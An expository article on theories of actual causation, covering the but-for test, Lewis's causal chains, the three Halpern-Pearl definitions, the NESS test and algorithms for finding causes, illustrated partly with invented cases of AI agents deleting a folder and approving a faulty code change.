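# Theories of actual causation and their use for AI side effects and responsibility

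## Actual causation, causal models and the but-for test

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it caused, while general causation relates kinds of events. "David got cancer last year because he smoked heavily for 30 years" is a claim about actual causation, and "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. Joseph Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) uses examples like these to draw the distinction. Philosophers also call actual causation "token causation" and general causation "type causation".

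We can know what generally causes a type of event without knowing what caused a particular instance. An investigator may know that faulty brakes, heavy rain and drunk driving all cause accidents, and still not know which of them caused last night's crash. *Type and Token Causality*, an online essay on causal inference, gives an example from machine learning in which an agent tries to push a block in a space with several obstacles. Any obstacle can in general affect whether the block moves, but in a given run only those close enough to the block do.

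### Cause, responsibility, blame and harm

Most outcomes have many causes, so calling an event a cause says rather little about it. In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis asked what it takes to be a cause at all, and declined to pick out one cause as "the" cause. Responsibility, blame and harm each require something more than causation.

Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers an election that Mr. B wins 11–0. Under the definition of causation that Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2005, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, just as each of the six winning voters would be in a 6–5 election. The voters' degree of responsibility differs between the two elections. In the 6–5 election, any one of the winning voters could change the result by switching, so each has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election, five others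 would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so each has responsibility 1/6.

Blame also depends on what the agent knew, or should have known. In Halpern's example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets is the only cause of the prisoner's death and has responsibility 1, while each of the ten has blame 1/10.

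Harm also involves a comparison with how the victim would otherwise have fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes Quentin, a cancer patient whose chemotherapy weakens his immune system, so that he catches flu and dies of pneumonia in February. Without treatment the cancer would have killed him in January. The chemotherapy is a cause of his death, but it gave him an extra month, so on a simple better-or-worse comparison it did him no harm.

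Actual causes have to be computed before responsibility, blame or causal harm. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that scores for all three take the full set of actual causes as input. A cause missing from that set will also be missing from the scores.

### Causal models

A formal test of causation needs a formal description of the case. The usual one is a causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each saying how the others fix its value. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and those values are the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Four variables come from outside: whether the gas is connected (0 or 1), the knob setting (0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter (0 or 1) and whether the meat is on (0 or 1).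 Three equations do the rest:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Suppose the context is that the grill is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. Working down the list, we get a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and meat cooked to level 3, which is well done. The context determines all of these values.

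An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and solve again. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because an intervention affects only variables that depend on the one it sets. The equals sign therefore works like an assignment in a programming language. The flame determines how the meat cooks, but cooking the meat differently would not change the flame.

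The equations already contain causal information, so the method may seem circular. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The equations record general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses that knowledge to work out what started a particular fire.

A second worry, harder to dismiss, is that slightly different models of the same episode can lead to opposite conclusions about what caused an outcome. For example, smoking cannot count as a cause in a model of a lung cancer case that has no variable for smoking. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a merit, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. This fairly describes how people argue about causes, but it also gives whoever chooses the variables a good deal of influence over the answer.

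### Two cases

The following two cases are invented.

In running case 1, agent A deletes a shared folder at 12:00. Agent B has a job set to delete the same folder at 12:05, and when the job runs it finds nothing. Let A = 1 if agent A runs its job and B = 1 if agent B runs its own. DA and DB record whether each agent actually deletes the folder, and Loss records whether the folder is gone in the end. The equations are:

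- DA = A
- DB = B and not DA
- Loss = DA or DB

Under the second equation, B can delete only a folder that still exists. The context is A = 1 and B = 1. The table shows what happened, then the results of three interventions.

| | A | B | DA | DB | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

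Apart from the names, this is the best-known example in the field, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim and Suzy's rock gets there first. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) works through it with the same equations.

In running case 2, two reviewing agents approve a faulty change to a program, and either approval alone would have been enough to merge it. R1 = 1 if the first reviewer approves, R2 = 1 if the second approves, and Merge = R1 or R2. Both approvals are on record when the merge happens, and neither interferes with the other.

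Lewis later named the two patterns in his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986). In both, two events occur, either would have brought about the outcome without the other, and the outcome would not have happened without at least one of them. Case 1 is preemption, in which one process produces the outcome and so stops a backup from producing it. Case 2 is overdetermination, in which the two events have equal claims to being causes, and Lewis says that either both count as causes or neither does.

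### The but-for test

Lawyers have long asked whether an outcome would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Causal models make the question exact. Write M for the model, u for the context and φ for the outcome. In Halpern's formulation, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) when two conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
2. For some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ.

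The second line reads: in this model and context, if an intervention set X to x′, φ would be false.

In case 1, X is A and φ is Loss = 1. A = 1 and Loss = 1 are both true, so the first condition holds. The only other value of A is 0. Setting A to 0 makes DA = 0, which makes DB = 1, so Loss is still 1. The second condition therefore fails, and agent A's job is not a but-for cause of the loss. Agent B's job is not a but-for cause either. In case 2, setting R1 to 0 leaves R2 = 1 and Merge = 1, and setting R2 to 0 leaves R1 = 1 and Merge = 1. Neither reviewer's decision is a but-for cause of the merge, because the fault would have gone in anyway.

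This answer is plainly wrong for agent A, which deleted the folder. Halpern and Pearl mention a legal example with the same structure, in which two fires advance on a house and one burns it down before the other arrives. They report that many juries would call the first fire the actual cause, even if the second would certainly have destroyed the house. Nearly all philosophers also count the preempting event as a cause in such cases, though the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Beckers and Vennekens disagree.

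Testing the agents together does not help much. Woydt and colleagues allow a but-for cause to consist of several events, provided no smaller part of it passes the test alone. A and B then pass as a pair, since Loss is 0 when both are 0. Naming the pair as the cause is reasonable for the two reviewers, who did the same thing, but in the folder case it treats agent B, which deleted nothing, the same as agent A. This happens because eliminating DA and DB from the equations leaves Loss = A or B, which has the same form as Merge = R1 or R2. The cases differ in the steps between the acts and the outcome, and a test that changes only the acts and then checks the outcome cannot detect that difference.

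The but-for test is still useful because, in these cases, it errs only by missing causes. Halpern proves that any single event that passes the test also counts as a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Passing is therefore good evidence of causation, but failing is weak evidence against it when a backup or duplicate may have been present. Woydt and colleagues add that counterfactual explanations, a common way of explaining an AI system's output by the change that would have altered it, rely on but-for reasoning and so miss preemption and overdetermination.

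### Lewis's chains

Lewis's 1973 proposal applies the but-for test one step at a time. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, by their similarity to the actual world. "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true, roughly, when the most similar worlds without c are also worlds without e. If this conditional is true and c and e both occurred, then e causally depends on c, which is the but-for test restated. A causal chain is a sequence of events in which each event after the first depends on the one before. One event causes another when a chain leads from the first to the second, even if the second does not depend directly on the first.

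A variant of the folder case shows how this helps. At 11:58 agent A posts a notice that it will handle the deletion. Agent B reads the notice and cancels its job, and A issues the delete command at 12:00. The loss does not depend on A's taking on the work, because B would otherwise have done it. But the loss does depend on the command at 12:00, since B had cancelled its job by then, and the command depends on A's having taken on the work. A chain of two steps therefore leads from A to the loss, and no such chain starts from B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example with the same structure, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger.

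For Lewis, the nearest world without the command at 12:00 is one where everything, including the notice, happens as it did until just before 12:00, and then the command is somehow not given. He rejects the backward reasoning that without the command, A would never have taken on the work, and so B would have gone ahead.

The altered case is early preemption, in which something cuts off the backup before the main process has finished. The original case is late preemption, in which only the outcome itself cuts off the backup. B's job stays in place until 12:05, then fails because the folder is already gone. If we removed any event between A's job and the loss, such as the server starting to carry out the command, B's job would delete the folder five minutes later. The loss therefore depends on none of these events, and Lewis's chain does not connect A's job to the loss. Lewis admitted in the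 *Postscripts* that such cases are "quite commonplace" and that he had ignored them for years.

Lewis had ignored these cases because he thought he could handle them easily by describing the outcome more precisely. The folder's disappearance at 12:00 is arguably a different event from its disappearance at 12:05, and the earlier one does depend on agent A. That description is right for a user who needed the folder at 12:03, but describing every outcome this precisely would count far too many things as causes. Lewis gave the example of a man who eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly changes the time of death, but nobody would say that the dinner killed him. By the same reasoning, a virus scan that slowed the server by a second would become a cause of the lost folder. Lewis saw that he would need a strict standard for what counts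 as the same event in some cases and a loose one in others, and he had no rule for choosing between them.

Lewis tentatively repaired the theory by considering the process by itself. The process that ran from A's job to the loss is just like the one that would have run without agent B, and in that case the loss would have depended on A. Lewis called this quasi-dependence and counted it as a link in a causal chain. He was never quite satisfied with it, and by 2000 he had moved to a different theory.

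Another problem with chains is that they make causation transitive, so a cause of an event's cause is always a cause of the event. In a much-discussed example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and so walks on unhurt. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to walk on, but it sounds odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. Lewis accepted this conclusion. Others take the example as a reason to look for a treatment of preemption that doesn't rely on chains.

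Lewis sets aside cases of overdetermination in a footnote to the 1973 paper because, he writes, "I lack firm naive opinions about them". Taken literally, his chain account implies that neither reviewer in case 2 is a cause of the merge, since no event between either approval and the merge supplies the missing dependence. Leaving such cases unresolved may be acceptable in metaphysics, but it is less acceptable for a team that has to decide which reviewer to fix.

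Most later work uses causal models instead of similarity between worlds. The Halpern–Pearl definitions apply the but-for test while holding chosen facts fixed, such as the fact that B deleted nothing, and the NESS test uses sets of conditions sufficient for the outcome. No definition is generally accepted. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls a universal mathematical definition elusive and notes that some authors have stopped looking for one. Halpern knows of no way to prove a definition right and thinks the most one can do is show that it is useful.

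In AI, a theory of actual causation can be useful for at least three purposes. A designer who adds an impact penalty to an agent's reward wants to know how much the agent itself changed its surroundings, compared with some baseline. An engineer whose agents failed a task together wants to know which agent and which step to correct, and perhaps how to divide the blame. A researcher who gives a language model stories like Suzy and Billy's wants to know whether its causal judgments agree with people's or with a formal definition, since the two may differ.

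## How the Halpern–Pearl definitions repair the but-for test

The but-for test fails for agent A because agent B's job takes over as soon as we remove A's. We can repair the test by keeping B's job from taking over while we run it. Halpern and Pearl describe this idea as contingent dependence, meaning that an outcome may depend on its cause only under some further supposition. In their example of two fires, the loss of the house depends on the first fire if we suppose that firefighters arrive after the first fire and before the second. But some suppositions pick out the wrong cause. If we suppose that nobody lit the first fire, the loss depends on the second one, which in fact burned nothing. Halpern and Pearl therefore need a rule about which suppositions to allow, and the three versions of their definition differ only in that rule.

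### Three conditions, three versions

The candidate cause X = x may be one event or several together. As Halpern sets the definition out, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) when three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- **AC2.** Under an allowed supposition about other variables, φ would have been false if X had taken some other value.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

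AC1 limits causes to things that happened. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too. AC2 makes the main change to the but-for test.

The original version of 2001 divides the variables into two groups. Z contains X and, roughly, the variables through which X acts. W contains the rest, and we may set it to any values w, including values it never had. AC2 then has two parts:

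- (a) For some x′ and w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- (b) For every subset Z′ of Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, where z\* stands for the actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under the supposition W = w. Part (b) checks that this supposition doesn't remove the outcome by itself. If we return X to its actual value and keep W = w, the outcome must occur, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

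In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the original Halpern–Pearl definition. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own, so Death = (Loads and Fires) or Third. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of death, because the death would have depended on whether that gun was loaded if the second man had fired and the third had not.

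The updated 2005 version blocks this by strengthening part (b). The outcome must now return for every subset W′ of W, which means it must return even when we keep only part of the supposition. If we keep the third man from shooting but leave the second as he was, the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded, so loading it no longer counts as a cause.

More counterexamples followed, several of which exploit the freedom to give W values it never had. Halpern cites one by Jonathan Livengood, in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, they become causes under both the original and updated versions. This is because W can be set so that eight of the winner's supporters vote for the third candidate, which makes the result 9–2–8. If one of the two losing voters had also chosen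 the third candidate, there would have been a 9–9 tie, so that voter's actual vote makes the difference between a victory and a tie.

Adding variables, or ranking some suppositions as more normal than others, deals with most such cases, but Halpern did not always find these fixes satisfactory. His modified version of 2015 removes the freedom itself. We may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had:

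- For some set W with actual values w\*, and some x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ.

Part (b) is now unnecessary, because setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing and φ is still true. In the election, holding any of the actual votes fixed leaves the winner far ahead whatever the two losing voters do.

### Suzy and Billy

Suzy and Billy's rock throwing has the same structure as running case 1, with Suzy in the place of agent A. Let ST and BT record whether each throws, SH and BH whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The equations are SH = ST, BH = BT and not SH, and BS = SH or BH. Both throw, so ST, BT, SH and BS are 1 and BH is 0. Under the modified version, the test for Suzy's throw goes as follows:

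1. ST = 1 and BS = 1 are both true, so AC1 holds.
2. We hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. SH becomes 0. The equation for BH would now give 1, but the intervention overrides it. BS is therefore 0, and AC2 holds.
3. ST is a single variable, so there is nothing smaller to consider, and AC3 holds.

Suzy's throw is a cause. The variables we held fixed, their values, and the alternative value of the cause together prove this, and Halpern calls this combination a "witness". Here the witness is BH held at 0, with ST changed to 0.

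To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we set BT to 0. Suzy's rock still hits, and we cannot hold SH at 0 because its actual value is 1. The bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

The older versions reach the same verdicts with a longer argument. For Suzy, we can suppose that Billy doesn't throw, in which case the bottle shatters only if she does. The same argument with the roles swapped fails part (b) for Billy, because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and we reset BH to its actual value of 0.

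In running case 1, we hold DB at 0, since B deleted nothing, and set A to 0. Loss becomes 0, so agent A's job is a cause of the loss. Agent B's job is not a cause by itself, and it is no longer part of a joint cause, as it was when we applied the but-for test to A and B together. This is because A passes alone and AC3 excludes any larger set that contains A.

The witness is a strange scenario in which B's job runs at 12:05, finds the folder and doesn't delete it. Halpern and Pass admit that holding facts fixed looks ad hoc at first, but they defend it with the example of a loan decision. Suppose that gender affects the decision both through salary and through a prejudiced perception of how reliably the applicant will repay. Someone who wants to know only the effect through salary can hold that perception fixed and vary gender. Holding DB fixed similarly isolates the effect that A's job has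 on the loss through A's deletion.

### When either event would have been enough

Halpern's forest fire example shows how the versions differ. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1), and the forest burns (FF = 1). If the fire needed both, FF = L ∧ MD, and both the lightning and the match are but-for causes. Each is therefore a cause under all three versions, because a but-for cause satisfies every form of AC2 with nothing held fixed.

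If lightning (L) and an arsonist's dropped match (MD) were each enough to start the forest fire (FF), then FF = L or MD. Under the original and updated versions, we may test the lightning by supposing that the arsonist dropped no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and the match is a cause by the same argument. The modified version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so we can't suppose this when testing the lightning, because the arsonist did drop a match. Changing L or MD alone leaves the fire burning, but changing both prevents it. Under this version, the cause is L = 1 and MD = 1 together, and each event is only part of it.

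Halpern sees merit in both treatments. Calling each event a cause is closer to ordinary speech, and he suggests treating "part of a cause" in the modified version as the equivalent of what people ordinarily call a cause. But the modified version, unlike the older ones, distinguishes a fire that needed both events from one that either event alone could have started.

Running case 2 has the same equation, Merge = R1 or R2. Each approval is a cause of the merge under the older versions, while under the modified version the two approvals together are the cause. The joint answer is more informative for a team deciding what to fix, since correcting one reviewer would not have kept the fault out. If the team is asking whether a particular reviewer contributed, it is enough that the reviewer's approval is part of the cause.

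Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two. In the forest fire example, the proof amounts to moving the match from the joint cause into the supposition. The table shows how the verdicts narrow from one version to the next.

| Event | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause |
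| Lightning, when either event was enough | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| A losing vote, with a third candidate | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Loading the unfired gun | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

### The antidote

A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin who had planned to poison the coffee decides not to, and the victim survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival. Under the original and updated definitions it did, because they let us suppose that the assassin poisoned the coffee. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to poison the coffee. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ.

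A variant from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock is harder. The assassin, perhaps wanting to make the bodyguard look good, poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the victim was never in danger. Yet the antidote is a cause of survival under all three versions of the definition. Because the poison was actually in the coffee, we may hold its presence fixed, and the victim then survives only if the antidote is there too.

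Let N = 1 if there is no poison. The equations for the variant are then N = not Antidote and Survive = Antidote or N. If we treat B's job as given and leave out the intermediate variable DA, running case 1 reduces to DB = not A and Loss = A or DB. The two models have the same equations and the same actual values, so a definition that uses only these must count both the bodyguard and agent A as causes, or neither. Most people want to call agent A a cause but not the bodyguard. To separate the two cases, Halpern adds a ranking of worlds by normality, which excludes the witness in which the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote.

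### The choice of variables

The rock-throwing result depends on including SH and BH. Without them, Suzy and Billy are as alike as the lightning and the match. An example from Ned Hall shows how far the answer can move. An engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Halpern compares three models of the story:

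- One variable records which track the train takes. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival under any version.
- Two variables record whether each track is blocked. Neither is, but the older versions let us suppose that the left one was, and flipping the switch becomes a cause. Under the modified version it is still not a cause.
- Two variables record whether the train is on the left track and whether it is on the right. We can hold "not on the left" fixed and undo the flip, which leaves the train on neither track. Flipping the switch is then a cause under all three versions.

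Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the model's variables can take. Two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant in a river, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older versions, the smaller polluter may also be a cause, depending on how much the larger one could have dumped. If the larger one could have dumped 50 kilograms, the smaller one is a cause, because its 60 kilograms would then have made the difference. If the larger one could only have dumped 0 or 100, the smaller one is not a cause. This dependence is hard to justify, since the larger company did not dump 50 kilograms in either case.

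Extra variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Suppose we add three variables to the forest-fire model: one for a fire due to lightning only, one for a fire due to the match only, and one for a fire due to both. The first two are 0 in the actual case. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself even under the modified version. The same is true of the match. If we add only the variable for a fire due to the match alone, the lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is no longer part of any cause.

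Halpern defends this dependence on the choice of variables as a feature, since the variables reflect what the modeller cares about. But it is awkward in running case 2. Adding a variable for "merged on the second approval alone" makes the first reviewer the only cause of the merge, and adding the opposite variable makes the second reviewer the only cause, even though the reviewers' conduct is the same. Anyone who uses the definition to apportion fault therefore needs an independent reason for the choice of variables, such as log evidence that the system treats the two approvals differently.

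This flexibility also weakens the usual evidence for the definitions, which is how well they handle examples. In one of Halpern's examples, five people on a ranch vote under a complicated rule. Intuitively, he thinks two of the votes caused the result, but the modified definition counts only one as a cause in the simplest model. When he adds variables for the parts of the rule, it counts both. Such an example tests the definition and the model together. Halpern knows of no way to prove a definition right and asks only that it be useful.

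### Finding causes by computer

The Halpern–Pearl definitions can be hard to apply to cases larger than Suzy and Billy's. In a model with 20 variables, we could hold fixed more than half a million different sets of facts while testing one event. Under the modified version, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether holding a given set of facts fixed shows that the event is a cause, but no known method finds the right set quickly in every case. For a joint cause, we must also show that no smaller set of events would do, which makes the problem somewhat harder (complete for a class called Dᴾ). In general models, the problem is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty under the original and updated versions, so Halpern lists lower complexity as one benefit of his change.

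*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents a faster search that does not guarantee a complete answer. Earlier programs based on the definition mostly looked for one cause in models with yes-or-no variables and known equations. The paper's basic algorithm needs only a way to find out what would happen under a given intervention, such as a simulator. It changes one variable at a time, keeps the most promising changes, and extends each by changing one more variable or holding one more fixed. When a combination prevents the outcome, the algorithm records the cause and stops extending that combination. A scoring function determines which changes look promising, and the user must write one for each domain, which Reyd and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

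A second algorithm works backwards from the outcome through the causal graph. In running case 1, it would start from the variables that directly determine Loss, DA and DB, and find that DA is a cause when DB is held at 0. It would then replace DA with A, the variable that determines it, and find that A is also a cause with DB still held at 0. Reyd and colleagues prove that an exhaustive version of this search finds exactly the causes under the modified definition. In practice they combine it with the approximate search, which can miss some causes. They tested the algorithms on small random models and on a published attack scenario, which they enlarged and adapted to include random behaviour and variables with more than two values. The basic algorithm approximated the full set of causes. The additions usually improved the results, though leaving out the backward search could work better when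 causes were single events.

Restricting the type of model also helps. Engineers use fault trees to trace a system's failure to failures of its components through AND and OR gates. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives the example of a Dutch canal lock that opens for migrating fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to raise the alert. If all three fail, a cause under the modified version is a smallest set of failures whose repair would have let the lock open. The lock needed electricity and an alert from either the public or the operator, so each cause consists of the electricity failure together with one of the other two failures.

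Checking a proposed cause of this kind takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. We repair every failure in the set and see whether the system works, then put the failures back one at a time and see whether each makes the system fail again. For the original and updated versions, Caltais and colleagues prove that this check is NP-complete even in fault trees. Listing every cause can still take exponential time under any of the versions.

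They also find that two trees with identical behaviour can have different causes under the older versions. For example, the lock's failure can be written as "electricity, or public and operator" or, equivalently, as "electricity or public, and electricity or operator". If the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not, the original version counts the public's failure as a cause in a tree built from the second formula but not in one built from the first. Under the modified version, the causes among the basic failures depend only on the tree's overall logic, so they are the same in both trees.

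Running case 2 is a fault tree with a single OR gate, so these results cover it. They do not cover running case 1, because the equation DB = B and not DA needs negation, which the trees in the study do not contain. The faster check is therefore available for overdetermination but not for the preemption that the Halpern–Pearl definitions were designed to handle.

### Without a causal model, and without a definition

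Halpern and Pass (2025) restate the central idea without the equations. A is a cause of B when both are true and there is some other true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. A must also satisfy a minimality condition like AC3. This definition works in any framework that gives counterfactuals a meaning, including Lewis's similarity between worlds. It also allows causes that the equations cannot easily express, such as a person's belief or the fact that one of two things happened. They prove that it agrees with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition in causal models, given a suitable choice of which statements may serve as C.

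If C can be any true statement, everything true becomes a cause and the definition is empty. If C can only list the values of variables, the definition can give different answers from the modified version. For example, Bob is in a room with a bomb that a 100-digit code would defuse, and he runs away. Under the modified version, running away is a cause of the explosion, because there is some code he could have entered that would have prevented it. Under the restricted new definition, whether it is a cause depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, running away is not a cause, which seems fairer to Bob. Halpern and Pass think the modified version's answer is arguably right if the code has only one digit.

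*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that none of the existing definitions, including Beckers's, should be *the* definition of actual causation. It objects to the assumptions that the actual and imagined worlds share exactly the same background conditions, and that a single set of equations governs both what we observe and what happens when we intervene. In its example, a revision class helps students pass an exam, but none of them attends if they learn that they will pass regardless. The usual causal models exclude this kind of loop, in which attendance affects the result and fixing the result affects attendance.

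The loop by itself is not a strong objection because, as Halpern and Pearl point out, we can remove feedback by giving events times. Here the promise of a pass comes before the class and the exam comes after it. They also sketch an extension to models with loops. The assumption of shared background conditions is harder to defend when a process is random. If an agent chooses its actions partly by chance, running it again with one change may give a different result for reasons unrelated to the change. The search by Reyd and colleagues handles random models by running each intervention many times and counting the outcome as prevented when it occurs rarely enough. This is a workable substitute, but it measures how often the outcome would have occurred rather than answering the original question of whether it would have occurred on this occasion. *Counterfactual Spaces* leaves the search for better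 assumptions to future work and proposes no definition of its own.

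## The NESS test and its formal versions

The Halpern–Pearl definitions keep the but-for question but change the circumstances in which we ask it. In another approach, which comes mainly from law, we ask whether an event belonged to a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. An event can belong to such a group even if a backup would have produced the same outcome without it.

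### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

The idea descends from David Hume, who in one of his definitions called a cause an object regularly followed by another. John Stuart Mill noticed that different sets of conditions can each be enough for the same outcome. As Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) recount in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Mill took the whole set to be the cause, while the philosopher J. L. Mackie counted each condition in it as a cause.

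Mackie's 1965 version is the INUS condition, under which a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Pressing the igniter on a gas grill is an example. It does not produce a flame by itself, but it does when the gas is connected and the knob is open, and those two conditions are not enough without it. The whole set is unnecessary because someone could have lit the grill with a match.

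The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test in 1985 and developed it in 1988 and 2011. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, an event is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) traces both Mackie's condition and Wright's test to *Causation in the Law* (1959) by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

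In the standard case for the test, two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Neither is a but-for cause, since the other would have done the same damage. But each fire, together with the dry timber and the other conditions it needed, forms a set that is sufficient for the damage and would be insufficient without that fire, so both are causes. Wright calls such cases duplicative. In the preemptive version, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. Only the early fire is a cause, because the late fire needed a house that was still standing.

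### Causal and logical sufficiency

If "sufficient" meant only that the outcome follows logically from the conditions, the test would give absurd results. In running case 1, agent B's job ran (B = 1) and deleted nothing (DB = 0). An engineer can deduce from these two facts together, but from neither alone, that agent A had already deleted the folder. A purely logical test would therefore count B's job at 12:05 as a cause of A's deletion at 12:00.

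Wright therefore requires causal sufficiency, which means that the conditions satisfy the whole "if" part of a causal law and the outcome is its "then" part. Causal laws have a direction, so the engineer's inference from B's failure back to A's deletion doesn't establish causal sufficiency.

Pearl had criticised NESS and similar proposals for relying on logical necessity and sufficiency, so he and Wright agree on this point. But Wright told Beckers that he was "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation" and sceptical of attempts to formalise the subject with causal models. Beckers thinks the scepticism about causal models is unnecessary, because an equation can be read as a set of causal laws. The equation Loss = DA or DB contains two laws: if A deletes the folder, it is gone, and if B deletes the folder, it is gone.

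### Halpern's objection

Halpern objects that Wright never defines "sufficient", and he shows the difficulty with a variant of one of Wright's examples. Claire poisons a cup of tea and Pamela drinks it. Before the poison can take effect, David shoots Pamela, killing her instantly. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for her death, but the drinking alone does not. Claire's act therefore seems to pass the test, even though David killed Pamela.

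Wright had replied that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect, so the set lacks a condition. Halpern agrees that this fact matters but doesn't see how it helps. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, she either lives until the poison kills her or dies before then. She ends up dead in both cases, so the original two conditions seem as sufficient as the longer list. He also asks where the list should stop, since some people might be immune to the poison and someone might have given Pamela an antidote in time.

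*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) addresses this problem by requiring a set to be strongly sufficient, meaning that it remains sufficient when we add any other facts that actually held. One such fact is that the victim did not die when the poison would have killed her. If we hold that fact fixed in a context without the shot, she survives, so the poisoning and the drinking are not strongly sufficient. But this definition requires a set to be sufficient in every context. If bad weather could cancel an election, no set of votes is enough to win it in all contexts, so the victory has no cause. Halpern responds by considering only some contexts, which someone has to choose.

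### Beckers's formal version

Beckers asks for sufficiency one equation at a time. His version has three steps, all relative to a model and its actual context:

- **Sufficiency.** A set of values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whenever those values hold, whatever values the other variables take.
- **Direct NESS cause.** C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there are facts W = w such that C = c and W = w both actually hold, together they are sufficient for E = e, and W = w alone is not. W may be empty.
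- **NESS cause.** C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

To answer Halpern's objection, let Poison works = Poisoned and Drank and not Shot, and let Death = Poison works or Shot. The tea doesn't appear in the equation for Death, so the poisoning could contribute only by making the poison work. The poison never worked, so no chain leads from Claire's act to the death. Because the shot is sufficient by itself, David's act is a direct NESS cause. Wright's extra condition, that Pamela was still alive, appears in the model as "not Shot".

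The equations can omit immunity and antidotes as background conditions, and Beckers points out that Wright also regarded any practical statement of a causal law as incomplete. But the answer still depends on the model. If we leave out the variable for whether the poison works and write Death = (Poisoned and Drank) or Shot, Claire's act becomes a direct NESS cause. Halpern was therefore right that the test needs an explicit model.

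Running case 1 works like the poisoning. A = 1 is sufficient for DA = 1, and DA = 1 is sufficient for Loss = 1, so agent A's job is a NESS cause of the loss. Agent B's job could affect the loss only through DB, but DB is 0 because A had already deleted the folder. DA = 1 is sufficient for DB = 0 whatever B does, so B's job is not a NESS cause.

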